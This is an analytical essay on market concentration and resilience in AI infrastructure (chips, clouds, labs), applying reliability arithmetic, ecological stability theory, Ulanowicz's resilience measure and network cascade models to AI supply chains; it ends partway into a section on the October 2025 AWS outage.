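# Efficiency and resilience in concentrated AI infrastructure

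## What concentration and resilience mean for AI infrastructure

AI infrastructure is the chain of suppliers behind every use of an AI model. It consists of the firms that design and make specialised chips, the operators of the data centres that house them, the cloud companies that rent out the machines, and the developers that train models and sell access to them. At nearly every point in this chain, a few companies hold most of the capacity. Concentration means that a few suppliers control a large share of some input, service or decision. It lowers costs and gives regulators fewer firms to watch. It may also bring systemic fragility, the tendency of one fault or shock to impair many users or functions at once. Ecologists, network scientists and reliability engineers studied the same trade-off in forests, power grids and reactors long before AI, and much of their vocabulary and arithmetic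 also applies to AI infrastructure.

### The layers of supply

The chain has five layers: chips, data centres, clouds, models, and the decisions that people and organisations make with models. A fault can start in any layer and spread to the layers that depend on it.

Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and developers. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest. Manufacturing is more concentrated than design. The Taiwanese company TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to the market researcher TrendForce, cited in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That market includes chips of every kind, and TSMC's share is even higher for AI chips. According to Epoch AI,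 the company has the vast majority of capacity for the most advanced processors and essentially all capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply that memory, a fast type known as high-bandwidth memory.

These inputs differ in how much of their supply goes to buyers outside AI. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor output. After a shock, AI firms could try to outbid phone makers for processors, but they would have almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory.

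The five hyperscalers, the largest operators of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI, whose ownership data end in 2025. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, converting each chip into Nvidia H100 processors by peak speed, so a million of Google's seventh-generation TPU chips count as 2.3 million. These shares are approximate because peak speed is only a rough guide to useful work. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, or about 25% of the world total, compared with just over 5% for all Chinese companies together, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad.

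The share of AI chips a company owns is a poor guide to some risks. Google's chips are spread across many buildings, so a fire in one leaves the others running. The share matters for risks that can affect all of an owner's chips, such as a bad software update across the whole fleet, a stolen administrator account or a court order.

The cloud layer is less concentrated, and its concentration has recently fallen slightly. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon took 26% of business spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, or about 61% together, according to figures from the market researcher Synergy reported by the trade journalist Haranas (2026) in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows that their combined share rose from 61% in 2023 to 63% in 2025. It has now returned to its 2023 level, in a market about two and a half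 times as large. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered the top ten for the first time. Anthropic's entry adds less variety than the ranking suggests, because the company rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google. A customer who leaves Amazon's cloud for Anthropic's may still be running on Amazon's machines.

OpenAI's ChatGPT drew 56.6% of visits to the seven largest chatbot websites in October 2026, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Anthropic's Claude 11.7%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates by the web-traffic firm Similarweb. ChatGPT's share of traffic fell from roughly 76% to around 53% in a year, according to Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026*, but three firms still hold most of the market. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude account for 89% of the time people spend in AI assistant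 apps, as reported in Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground*.

Visits and app hours don't count the use of models that businesses build into their own software, or most use of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer. Revenue is another rough measure. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

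Nobody publishes a comparable market share for the top layer, decisions. The concern there is often monoculture, where many users rely on the same component, model or method. Monoculture and concentration can each occur without the other. A thousand companies that each run the same open-weight model on their own servers have no supplier in common, yet they share all of the model's weaknesses. Conversely, the hyperscalers' clouds offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and open-weight developers side by side, so an outage at one cloud company can stop several quite different models.

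### Who owns the computing power and who uses it

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory just under 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 615,000. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. The central estimates total about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide, or 12 million if chips take longer to install. The five leading developers therefore probably used less than half of the total, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for 15% to 20% of it. The remaining capacity ran recommendation systems at Google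 and Meta, smaller developers' models, open-weight models and other workloads.

That share may not stay small. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch AI assumes that the two labs start at 20% and quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% of the total within five. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Ownership may also shift. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the chip company Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to enable over 20 gigawatts of capacity for the two labs by the end of 2028. For comparison, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

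Both labs have meanwhile been adding computing suppliers, which has created shared dependencies that ownership shares do not capture. OpenAI's computing power used to come mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud CoreWeave, and Anthropic's from Amazon and Google, so the labs had no main supplier in common. OpenAI has since signed with Google and Amazon, while Anthropic has signed with CoreWeave and rents SpaceX capacity in Memphis. Each lab is now more likely to survive the loss of any one cloud. But Amazon, Google and CoreWeave each serve both labs, so a failure at one of them can affect both at once. How severe the effect would be depends on how each lab divides its work among its suppliers, which neither publishes in detail.

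### Why concentration pays

Some of the saving comes from scale. A chip costs about the same to design however many are built, which favours a company that can fill whole data centres with its own design. Google's TPUs make up almost 4 million of its 5 million H100-equivalents.

Pooling also raises utilisation, the fraction of the time that machines spend working. Suppose a hundred customers each need 100 chips on average, with a standard deviation of 30 from hour to hour. If each buys enough chips to cover demand two standard deviations above the average, each needs 160, for a total of 16,000. If one cloud serves them all and their peaks are independent, the individual swings largely cancel. The standard deviation of total demand is only 300, because it grows with the square root of the number of customers, so 10,600 chips give the same cover. Average utilisation rises from 63% to 94%. But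 if some event sends all hundred customers to their peaks in the same hour, the pool falls short by thousands of chips, while customers with their own chips still have enough.

Customers of a large cloud share its security staff in much the same way. The provider can afford round-the-clock specialists that a hospital or a small software firm could not. One repair protects every customer, but a faulty repair also reaches all of them.

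### Two meanings of resilience

Resilience has two technical meanings, and an argument about AI infrastructure can go wrong if it switches between them. The ecologist C. S. Holling distinguished them in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973) and gave them their present names in *Engineering Resilience versus Ecological Resilience* (1996). Engineering resilience is how fast a system returns to its normal state after a disturbance. Ecological resilience is how large a disturbance the system can absorb before it changes into a different state.

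Holling's favourite case was the spruce budworm, an insect that periodically strips the fir forests of eastern Canada. Its numbers swing wildly, so the forest does badly by the engineering measure. Yet the forest and the insect have persisted together through many outbreaks, and Holling thought the swings were part of the reason. Spraying insecticide held the numbers down, but it also left larger stretches of mature forest for the next outbreak to spread through, making the eventual disturbance bigger.

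For a cloud provider, engineering resilience is the number of hours it takes to restore service, and large providers have strong reasons to keep that number low. Ecological resilience concerns losses after which a system does not return to its previous state. A company that has let go the staff who once did a job by hand can manage for an afternoon without its AI system, but after a month it may have lost customers or have no one left who remembers the old procedure. A record of quick recoveries from small faults is weak evidence about what would happen in an outage that long.

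### Redundancy, diversity and shared causes

Redundancy means having more units or capacity than normal service needs, so that others can take over when one fails. Diversity means that the units differ, so that they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. Two identical data centres running identical software give redundancy without diversity. If a power line comes down at one, the other keeps running, but a bug that crashes one on a certain date will crash both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several units fail for the same reason.

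Diversity at one layer of AI infrastructure can hide a shared dependency at another. Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so a design flaw in one should not affect the others. But all three designers rely on TSMC for advanced packaging. A disruption there would delay new deliveries of all three types of chip, though those already in service would keep working.

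Backup AI providers are much less useful if the same cause can take them all down. Suppose a hospital uses an AI service that is down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year, and adds a second provider with the same record that it can switch to instantly. If the two fail independently, both are down for 1% of 1% of the year, or about 53 minutes. A third such provider would cut that to about 32 seconds.

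Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime has a cause that takes down all of them together, perhaps a cloud region they all rent or a software library they all use. Write *q* for the fraction of time one provider is down and *c* for the part of that downtime with a shared cause. The fraction of the year in which all *n* providers are down is then very nearly

*cq* + ((1 − *c*)*q*)ⁿ

The left-hand term does not contain *n*. No number of extra providers reduces it.

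| Part of each provider's downtime with a shared cause | One provider | Two providers, both down | Three providers, all down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 hours | 53 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1% | 88 hours | 1.7 hours | 53 minutes |
| 10% | 88 hours | 9.5 hours | 8.8 hours |

If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from shared causes, a second provider is well worth having because it removes nearly 80 hours of downtime. A third removes only about 42 minutes more. With just two providers, halving the shared fraction to a twentieth would cut total downtime to 5.2 hours, saving about six times as much as adding the third provider. Even if only 1% is shared, three providers do no better than two fully independent ones. The one-tenth figure is an assumption; reactor engineers estimate such fractions from failure records.

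The table's figures also depend on the surviving provider being able to carry the whole load. With two providers, each must keep enough capacity for everyone, so together they need twice the capacity in use. Three providers that can each carry half the load need only one and a half times as much, but any two failures at once then cause a shortage. If failures are independent, the three-provider arrangement falls short for 2.6 hours a year and the two-provider one for 53 minutes. If a tenth of each provider's downtime is shared, the figures rise to 10.9 and 9.5 hours, so the extra capacity removes a much smaller proportion of the shortage. Spare machines have been hard to find in 2026 in any case, and a backup contract is of little use if the backup provider is full. Epoch AI noted in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30% that year.

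### What the cases have to settle

Whether concentration raises systemic fragility depends on how large providers compare with the small ones that would exist otherwise, which may well be less reliable. Suppose one large provider is down 1% of the time, and a hundred small ones are each down 2% of the time, independently. The average user is worse off with the small providers. But with the large provider, everyone loses service at once, for about 88 hours a year, while the chance that even a fifth of the small ones are down at the same time is negligible. Which arrangement is safer depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of people affected. For example, ambulances can drive to the next hospital when one hospital's system fails, but not when every hospital's system fails. The small providers also lose their advantage if they all run the same software.

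The other question is how much diversity or redundancy is enough. By the arithmetic above, that depends mainly on the fraction of failures that share a cause, the cost of capacity that sits idle most of the year, and the layer at which supposedly separate suppliers share a dependency.

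## Food webs and the balance between efficiency and spare pathways

Ecologists once took it almost for granted that a community with many species is more stable than one with few. Robert MacArthur explained this in 1955 by arguing that losing one route matters less when energy can reach a predator by several. The idea seems to carry over to AI supply, with cloud providers and chipmakers in place of prey, but later work found that it holds only under certain conditions. The best-known attempt to quantify the right balance between efficiency and spare pathways also has faults that matter a good deal for AI.

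### Why large random communities tend to be unstable

In 1972 Robert May, a physicist turning to ecology, asked what a small disturbance does to a large community at equilibrium. May's model has *S* species. Left alone, each would drift back to its equilibrium number at the same rate, which May set to 1. Any species affects any other with probability *C*, and the strength of the effect is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, with standard deviation σ. When *S* is large, the community almost certainly recovers if

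σ√(*SC*) < 1

and almost certainly does not if the left side exceeds 1.

Each species feels the effects of about *SC* others. Because those effects are random, they partly cancel, so their combined size grows only with the square root of their number. Once the combined effect is stronger than the tendency to return to equilibrium, a small disturbance grows instead of dying away. More species, more links and stronger effects all bring the food web closer to that point.

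The arrangement of the links also affects stability. May found that a community of 12 species with 15% of the possible links had essentially no chance of being stable. When the same number of links was confined to three separate groups of four species, the chance rose to 35%.

The result is hard to reconcile with the diversity of real ecosystems, as the ecologist Stefano Allesina notes on his laboratory's website, and it is still debated. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) is an influential reply. In May's model, the effect of hares on lynx is independent of the effect of lynx on hares. In nature, the two effects have opposite signs. More hares feed more lynx, which then eat more hares, and this feedback dampens changes in their numbers. With a tenth of all pairs linked and σ at 0.5, May's criterion allows about 40 species. If every link joins a predator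 to its prey, the limit rises to about 300. If the species in each linked pair either help each other or harm each other, it falls to 14. The interaction strengths come from the same distribution in all three cases, so the pairing of signs accounts for the whole difference.

Some realistic features made the communities less stable. When Allesina and Tang arranged the predator–prey links as in a standard model of real food webs, the largest community with an even chance of stability shrank from 314 species to 149. Predator–prey webs were also less stable when most links were weak, though many ecologists had thought this stabilising.

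So extra links can steady a network or unsettle it, depending on how one partner's decline affects the other. When a cloud company invests in an AI lab that then spends the money on the company's machines, the relationship looks more like mutual help than predation, because each suffers if the other falters. The comparison is loose because these criteria concern small disturbances near an equilibrium, and a market growing as fast as AI computing isn't near one. The criteria also don't cover the large shocks that Holling's ecological resilience is about.

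### Insurance from species that differ

Stability in May's sense requires every species to return to its old numbers. A farmer grazing cattle on a meadow cares more about the total amount of grass, and that total can hold steady while individual species rise and fall.

Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau (1999) gave this idea its standard form, the insurance hypothesis, in *Biodiversity and Ecosystem Productivity in a Fluctuating Environment*. In their model, each species responds to changing conditions in its own way. Having more species reduces the swings in total output, because some species do well when others do badly. It can also raise average output, if the species best suited to current conditions takes over most of the production.

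How much the swings shrink depends on how alike the species' responses are. Take *n* equally productive species whose outputs vary by the same amount, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them. The variability of the total, as a fraction of one species' variability, is

√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / *n*)

If species' fluctuations are uncorrelated, four species together are half as variable as one, and a hundred are a tenth as variable. With a correlation of 0.5, four species still have 79% of the variability of one, and adding more never brings it below 71%. Adding backup AI providers that share a cause of failure similarly reduces risk only up to a limit.

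Field experiments support the first effect and help to explain it. In *Stabilizing effects of biodiversity arise from species-specific dynamics rather than interspecific interactions*, Meng, Luo and colleagues (2025) used 34 grassland experiments in Europe and North America that had grown the same species both alone and in mixtures. From the single-species plots, they calculated how variable each mixture would be if its species did not interact, and compared that with the real mixture. The calculated mixtures showed most of the stabilising effect. Competition made the average species' output about 48% more variable, but it also made the species' fluctuations less synchronised, and these two changes roughly cancelled out.

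A diversity of AI suppliers could provide insurance without any coordination among them, as long as they react differently to the same events. Records of when each one failed might show whether they do, which can't be determined from the number of suppliers alone.

### Ulanowicz's measure

Neither line of work shows how much efficiency a network should give up to keep alternative routes. The ecologist Robert Ulanowicz built a measure for that purpose from information theory, the mathematics of uncertainty that Claude Shannon developed for communication. *Quantifying sustainability* (Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues, 2009) gives the fullest account.

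The measure starts from a list of every flow in a network, such as the carbon passing from each species to every other in a year. Dividing each flow by the total of all flows gives *p*ᵢⱼ, the probability that a randomly chosen unit of carbon moves from *i* to *j*. The share of all flow that leaves *i* is *p*ᵢ, and the share that enters *j* is *p*ⱼ.

Efficiency, in this scheme, is the mutual information between origin and destination:

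*X* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln(*p*ᵢⱼ / *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)

It is high when a unit's destination can be predicted from its source, as when each source feeds a single destination of its own, and zero when knowing the source does not help predict the destination.

Redundancy is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains:

*R* = −Σ *p*ᵢⱼ ln(*p*ᵢⱼ² / *p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ)

It has two parts, which add together: how unsure one is of the destination after learning the origin, and how unsure one is of the origin after learning the destination. The degree of order is efficiency as a fraction of the two together:

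α = *X* / (*X* + *R*)

The resilience score is −α ln α. It is zero when α is 0, where flows have no order, and when α is 1, where no alternative routes exist. It peaks at α = 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

Redundancy here means the variety of routes in use, which is narrower than its meaning in engineering. A route with no flow adds nothing to it, so an AI lab's contract for emergency capacity at a second cloud would not change the score until the lab started using that capacity.

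Ulanowicz and colleagues applied the measure to part of a wetland food web in southern Florida, where carbon passes from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes. They treated this part as if it stood alone and compared it with two hypothetical versions. In one, the fish route, which is the most efficient, has displaced the others. In the other, the fish have died, perhaps from a virus, and turtles and snakes carry more of the flow. The table gives flows in milligrams of carbon per square metre per year, with efficiency and redundancy multiplied by the total flow.

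| Routes from prawns to alligators | Total flow | Efficiency | Redundancy | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtles, fish and snakes | 102.6 | 53.9 | 121.3 | 0.31 |
| Fish only | 121.8 | 100.3 | 0 | 1 |
| Turtles and snakes only | 99.7 | 44.5 | 68.2 | 0.39 |

If the alligators relied on fish alone, the total flow would be 19% higher, but a fish disease would cut off their food completely. With turtles and snakes also present, losing the fish reduces the total flow by only 3%. Redundancy falls by almost half in that case, and on this account the system has used its reserve to maintain its performance.

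On the same numbers, the resilience score rises slightly when the fish are removed, from 0.363 to 0.367, even though the wetland has lost one of its three routes and is less able to survive another loss. The paper also defines a fuller version of the score, which uses a different optimum and multiplies by total flow, and this rises too, from about 93 to 98. The score reflects how well balanced the remaining flows are and gives little weight to how many routes remain.

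### Where the optimum comes from

The peak is at 1/*e* because the slope of the curve −α ln α, which is −ln α − 1, reaches zero there. The calculation uses nothing about food webs. An earlier proposal multiplied efficiency by redundancy, which puts the best balance at α = 0.5, also for purely mathematical reasons. Ulanowicz and colleagues saw no reason to expect the best balance in nature to be at 1/*e*, so they added an adjustable exponent that can move the peak anywhere, and looked to data on real food webs to set it.

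The data came from an earlier comparison of food webs with networks assembled at random. That study described each network by two numbers. One is the effective number of links per species, *c*, and the other is the effective number of roles, *n*, which is roughly how many steps a unit of carbon takes before it leaves the system. They are related to the degree of order by

α = ln *n* / (ln *n* + 2 ln *c*)

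The random networks were widely scattered, but the real food webs all fell inside a rectangle that Ulanowicz and colleagues call the "window of vitality", with *c* between 1 and about 3 and *n* between 2 and 4.5.

Three of its sides have at least a rough explanation. A web with fewer than one link per species splits into separate pieces. An ecosystem needs at least two roles, such as producing organic matter and breaking it down. The upper limit on links comes from a version of May's criterion, which implies that a web can also fail by having too many connections. The fourth side, the upper limit of 4.5 roles, is arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges.

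Lacking a better criterion, Ulanowicz and colleagues took the centre of the window as the safest point, which gives α = 0.46. (The paper prints the centre as *c* = 1.25, but 0.46 requires *c* = 2, the actual midpoint.) But by the formula above, the window admits every α from 0.24 to 1, and the food webs inside it did not cluster around any point.

Whether an ecosystem counts as too ordered can depend on which optimum is used. Cone Spring, a small and much-studied spring ecosystem, has an α of 0.418, so it has room to become more ordered if the optimum is 0.46 but is already too ordered if the optimum is 0.37. In the paper's simulation of nutrient pollution, extra energy along the spring's main pathway raises α to 0.529, which is above both optima.

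The value of α also depends on how finely an observer divides the network. Almost all the food webs above 0.46 were early studies with only a few compartments, and more detailed ones tend to score lower. Robert Christian, who pointed out this tendency, also noted that the stable networks in a large random collection settled very close to 1/*e*, which also points to an optimum below 0.46. This is the paper's best evidence for 1/*e*, and the paper warns that its own optimum of 0.46 may be too high.

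Later researchers have mostly kept the plain formula and its peak at 1/*e*. Wei and Zhou (2026), in *On the existence of Ulanowicz's optimal structural resilience in complex networks*, proved that a network of any size from three nodes up can reach the peak. With two nodes, each can send only to the other, so the origin always determines the destination and α is always 1. For three or more nodes, the proof starts with two extreme networks. In a ring, where each node sends everything to the next, α is again 1. In a network where every node sends equally to all the others, α is below 1/*e*; with three nodes it is 0.23. Gradually blending the two patterns changes α continuously from one value to the other, so it must equal 1/*e* at some point.

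They also calculated the flows at the peak for a symmetrical network where each node has one main partner and divides the rest of its flow evenly among the other nodes. With ten nodes, about 76% of each node's flow goes to the main partner. With 10,000 nodes, about 61% does, and the rest is spread across very thin links to all the others.

The theorem's guarantee that a network can reach α = 1/*e* assumes that flows can go anywhere, so it doesn't cover networks whose possible links are already fixed. As Wei and Zhou note, the model leaves out costs, capacity limits and any response to a disturbance. The theorem also doesn't establish whether a network should aim for that value.

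### Four labs and four clouds

Suppose four AI labs each need 100 units of computing power and buy it from four clouds. In three of the four arrangements below, each cloud sells 100 units in total. Under the condition Wei and Zhou derived, a network with equal totals like these reaches the peak when its efficiency equals 2 ln 4 / (*e* + 1), or about 0.75. This happens when each lab buys about 83% of its computing power from its own main cloud and a little under 6% from each of the others.

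The last two columns of the table use only part of Ulanowicz's arithmetic. Each gives an effective number of clouds, calculated as *e* raised to the power of an entropy. Four equal suppliers count as four, while one large supplier and three tiny ones together count as little more than one.

| Arrangement | Efficiency | Redundancy | α | Resilience score | Effective clouds per lab | Effective clouds in the market |
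|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate cloud for each lab | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 83% from a main cloud, the rest spread evenly | 0.74 | 1.29 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 1.9 | 4 |
| Every lab spread evenly over all clouds | 0 | 2.77 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| All four labs on one cloud | 0 | 1.39 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row shows the flaw. If all labs use the same cloud, knowing which lab received a unit of computing gives no information about where it came from, so efficiency and α are both zero. Ulanowicz's scale therefore puts a monopoly at the redundant extreme, along with four labs that each split their purchases evenly among four clouds. α is zero whenever all labs divide their purchases in the same proportions, even if each buys 97% from one cloud and 1% from each of the others.

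The problem comes from adding the two parts of redundancy together. Under the monopoly, all the uncertainty is about which lab a given unit of the cloud's output will reach. This gives the cloud some protection, because it can lose one customer and keep three. There is no uncertainty about the labs' supplier, because they have only one. The two right-hand columns show the buyers' side separately, and they distinguish all four arrangements.

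Switching off a cloud does too. Suppose each of the four clouds has 20 units of spare capacity and a lab can quickly get more capacity from any cloud it already uses.

- With separate clouds, one failure leaves one lab with nothing. The other clouds have 60 spare units between them, but the lab has no software running there.
- With main clouds, the lab that loses its main supplier keeps 17 units. If the surviving clouds first make up the small losses of their own main customers, they have 43 units left for it, which brings it to 60. The other labs are unaffected.
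- With even spreading, every lab falls to 90.
- With one cloud, all four labs have nothing.

One lab at 60% and four labs at 90% have the same total shortage. Some people would prefer the first because the other three labs carry on as normal, and others would prefer the second because no lab is badly hurt. But no sensible ranking treats even spreading as equal to monopoly, as the resilience score does. The argument against even spreading is the cost of four contracts, four sets of engineers and software that has to run on several kinds of chip. A lab can estimate that cost in dollars, but the formula has no term for it.

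Adding the chip layer makes the score even more misleading. Suppose the clouds in the evenly spread arrangement buy their chips from four chipmakers, each supplying every cloud equally, and the chip layer carries the same total flow as the computing layer. For the two layers together, α is 0.20 and the resilience score is 0.32. Replacing the four chipmakers with a monopoly raises α to 0.25 and the score to 0.35, close to the maximum of 0.37.

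Most of that order comes from having layers, because a unit that leaves a chipmaker must go to a cloud rather than straight to a lab. An analyst who draws more layers will generally find more order. The real chip layer resembles the second version, since TSMC has essentially all the capacity for the packaging step that AI chips need. A map of AI supply that included TSMC could earn an excellent score because of how the analyst drew it.

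### Trade and road networks as a test

Goerner, Lietaer and Ulanowicz (2009) extended the measure from ecosystems to economies, and other researchers have since calculated it for many kinds of trade. Those studies are the closest thing to a test of how the measure would work for AI supply, because the trade they cover also involves a few large sellers, many buyers and occasional shocks.

Soybeans come closest to the monopoly case. In 2022 Brazil and the United States supplied about 87% of the world's exports. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *Dynamic structural resilience of international staple food trade networks*, calculated the score for trade in four crops from 1986 to 2022. Soybeans scored lowest, which they attributed to the heavy concentration of exporters. This is less of a success for the measure than it sounds, because the score was low due to a low efficiency term, which places soybean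 trade on the redundant side of the peak. Most importers buy from the same two countries, so knowing the buyer does little to identify the seller, just as with four labs on one cloud. Under the formula, the score would rise if the trade became more efficient, with each importer tied more closely to its own exporter, while adding new exporters might not raise it at all.

Wei and Zhou also removed countries one at a time and recalculated. Taking out Brazil, the United States or mainland China made the soybean score rise significantly. They read this as further evidence that the trade is too concentrated, which it may well be. But Brazil alone traded 79 million tonnes of soybeans in 2022, and a year without them would be a disaster for the importers. As with the fish in the Florida wetland, the score went up when the network lost something its members depended on. (The paper's results for rice,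 which scored highest, are doubtful for a different reason. Its list of leading rice exporters begins with Argentina, Brazil and Ukraine and leaves out India, Thailand and Vietnam.)

A better test compares the measure with what happened in a real crisis. Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and Fath (2017), in *Network structure impacts global commodity trade growth and resilience*, studied commodity trade from 1996 to 2012, a period that includes the 2009 slump. The networks with more redundancy lost less growth in the slump and gained more afterwards. This evidence comes from a single shock, and other differences between the commodities may explain part of the result. It still suggests that the variety of trade routes, from which the measure is calculated, is related to how well trade holds up in a slump and recovers.

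It does not support the peak. Kharrazi and colleagues describe all the networks they examined as rather redundant. Four years earlier, *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks* (Kharrazi, Rovenskaya and colleagues, 2013) had applied the measure to six networks, including oil, iron and steel, and world commodity trade, and concluded that they could become more efficient without becoming less robust. That conclusion follows from the formula if α is below the optimum, where extra redundancy lowers the score. Yet when the shock came, the more redundant networks did better. An adviser who had relied on the formula might have wrongly recommended less redundancy.

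The trade-off may not be universal. In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) simulated failures directly instead of using a formula for resilience. They modelled the roads in 40 American urban areas, slowed a random 5% of the road links to walking pace or below, and rerouted drivers. Delays rose by 9.5% in Los Angeles and by 56% in San Francisco, although the two have similar traffic on a normal day. Across the 40 areas, longer normal delays were weakly associated with longer added delays, the opposite of what we would expect if efficiency always came at the expense of resilience.

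For AI supply, then, α is modestly useful. Within one layer that has several suppliers of similar size, it shows whether labs are becoming more or less tied to separate clouds. It would have reflected the change when OpenAI and Anthropic, which once had no main supplier in common, both signed with Amazon, Google and CoreWeave. It could not have shown whether that change made a simultaneous failure more likely, and it cannot detect the risk in a layer with a single supplier. A regulator would learn more by repeating the road experiment, removing one supplier at a time and working out how much computing each lab has left. That requires knowing how much each lab buys from each cloud, how much spare capacity each cloud has and how long a lab needs to move its work. The companies hold those figures but publish few of them.

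## The AWS outage of October 2025 and the theory of network failure

On 19 and 20 October 2025, an accident came close to that experiment. A fault cut off one database in one region of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and services that relied on the region had trouble for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives enough detail to compare the outage with three well-known results in network science on the loss of hubs, the spread of overload, and networks that depend on each other.

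### Networks with hubs

Network scientists describe a system as a set of nodes joined by links. A node might be a computer, a company or a power station. In some networks, all nodes have a similar number of links. In others, known as scale-free networks, most nodes have only a few links and a small number, called hubs, have very many.

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, built a scale-free network and an evenly linked one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They then deleted nodes and measured the average length of the shortest route between the remaining nodes. When they deleted 5% at random, routes in the scale-free network did not get longer, because a random choice nearly always falls on a node with few links. When they deleted the 5% with the most links, routes doubled in length. Once they had deleted the 18% with the most links,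 the network broke into small pieces. In the evenly linked network, the choice of which nodes to delete made little difference to route lengths.

They found the same pattern in a map of the internet with 6,209 nodes. Losing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on route lengths, while losing the best-linked 2.5% more than tripled them, and the map fell apart at about 3%. (One figure in the paper is doubtful. It has the evenly linked network breaking up after random losses of 28%, but by standard theory such a network holds together until its nodes average only one link each. Starting from four links each, that takes losses of 75%.)

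### Overload that moves

In that model, a node stops working only if someone deletes it or it loses its connections. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, gave nodes another way to fail. In their model, one unit of traffic travels between every pair of nodes by the shortest route, so a node's load is the number of routes that pass through it. Each node can carry

capacity = (1 + *m*) × normal load

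where *m* is its spare margin. Deleting a node sends its traffic along other routes. Any node that this pushes over its capacity also fails, the traffic moves again, and the process continues until no remaining node has too much to carry.

In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20% spare capacity, deleting the most heavily loaded node shut down or cut off more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the network lost more than a fifth of its nodes. Deleting a random node usually did little. An evenly linked network had no cascades, even with 5% spare capacity.

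Motter and Lai also tested a map of the power grid of the western United States, whose nodes have fairly similar numbers of links but very unequal loads. Deleting the most heavily loaded node reduced the connected part of the grid to less than half its size, even when each node had capacity for twice its initial load, but deleting the nodes with the most links caused no large cascade. A map of AI supply that counts contracts could therefore miss the most dangerous node, the one that carries the most work.

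Motter (2004), in *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, found that deliberately removing more nodes and links right after the first failure makes the cascade in this model much smaller. The removed nodes stop sending and receiving traffic, which reduces the load on the rest.

### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks for control, and communication networks need electricity. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2010) models this with two networks of equal size. Each node is paired with one node in the other network, and the two depend on each other. A node works only while its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster in its own network. Deleting nodes in the first network disables their partners in the second. That cuts other nodes off from the second network's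 largest cluster, which disables their partners in the first, and so on.

For random networks with *k* links per node on average, the fraction of nodes that must survive the initial loss is

1/*k* for a single network, and 2.4554/*k* for two coupled ones.

With four links per node, a single network keeps a connected core until 75% of its nodes have failed, while the coupled pair collapses at 39%. The single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing, but the coupled pair collapses abruptly. About 31% of its nodes still work just before the threshold and almost none just after it, so an operator would get little warning.

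Coupling two networks also reverses the effect of hubs. Hubs protect a single network against random losses, but in a coupled pair, a hub in one network may depend on a poorly linked node in the other that is easily cut off.

Buldyrev and colleagues illustrated their model with the blackout that hit Italy on 28 September 2003. In their account, the shutdown of power stations disabled parts of a communication network, which shut down more power stations. The official inquiry's report, *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004), published by UCTE, the association of European grid operators, describes a different sequence. A Swiss power line failed at 3:01 a.m. when current jumped to a tree. Other lines took over its load, but one of them could carry the extra for only about 15 minutes, which the operators on duty did not know. Ten minutes later, the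 Swiss control centre telephoned Rome to ask for a small cut in Italy's imports. The cut took another ten minutes and was not enough. At 3:25 the second line failed, also after current jumped to a tree, probably because the overheated line had sagged. The remaining lines into Italy switched off about 12 seconds later, and the isolated Italian grid collapsed two and a half minutes after that.

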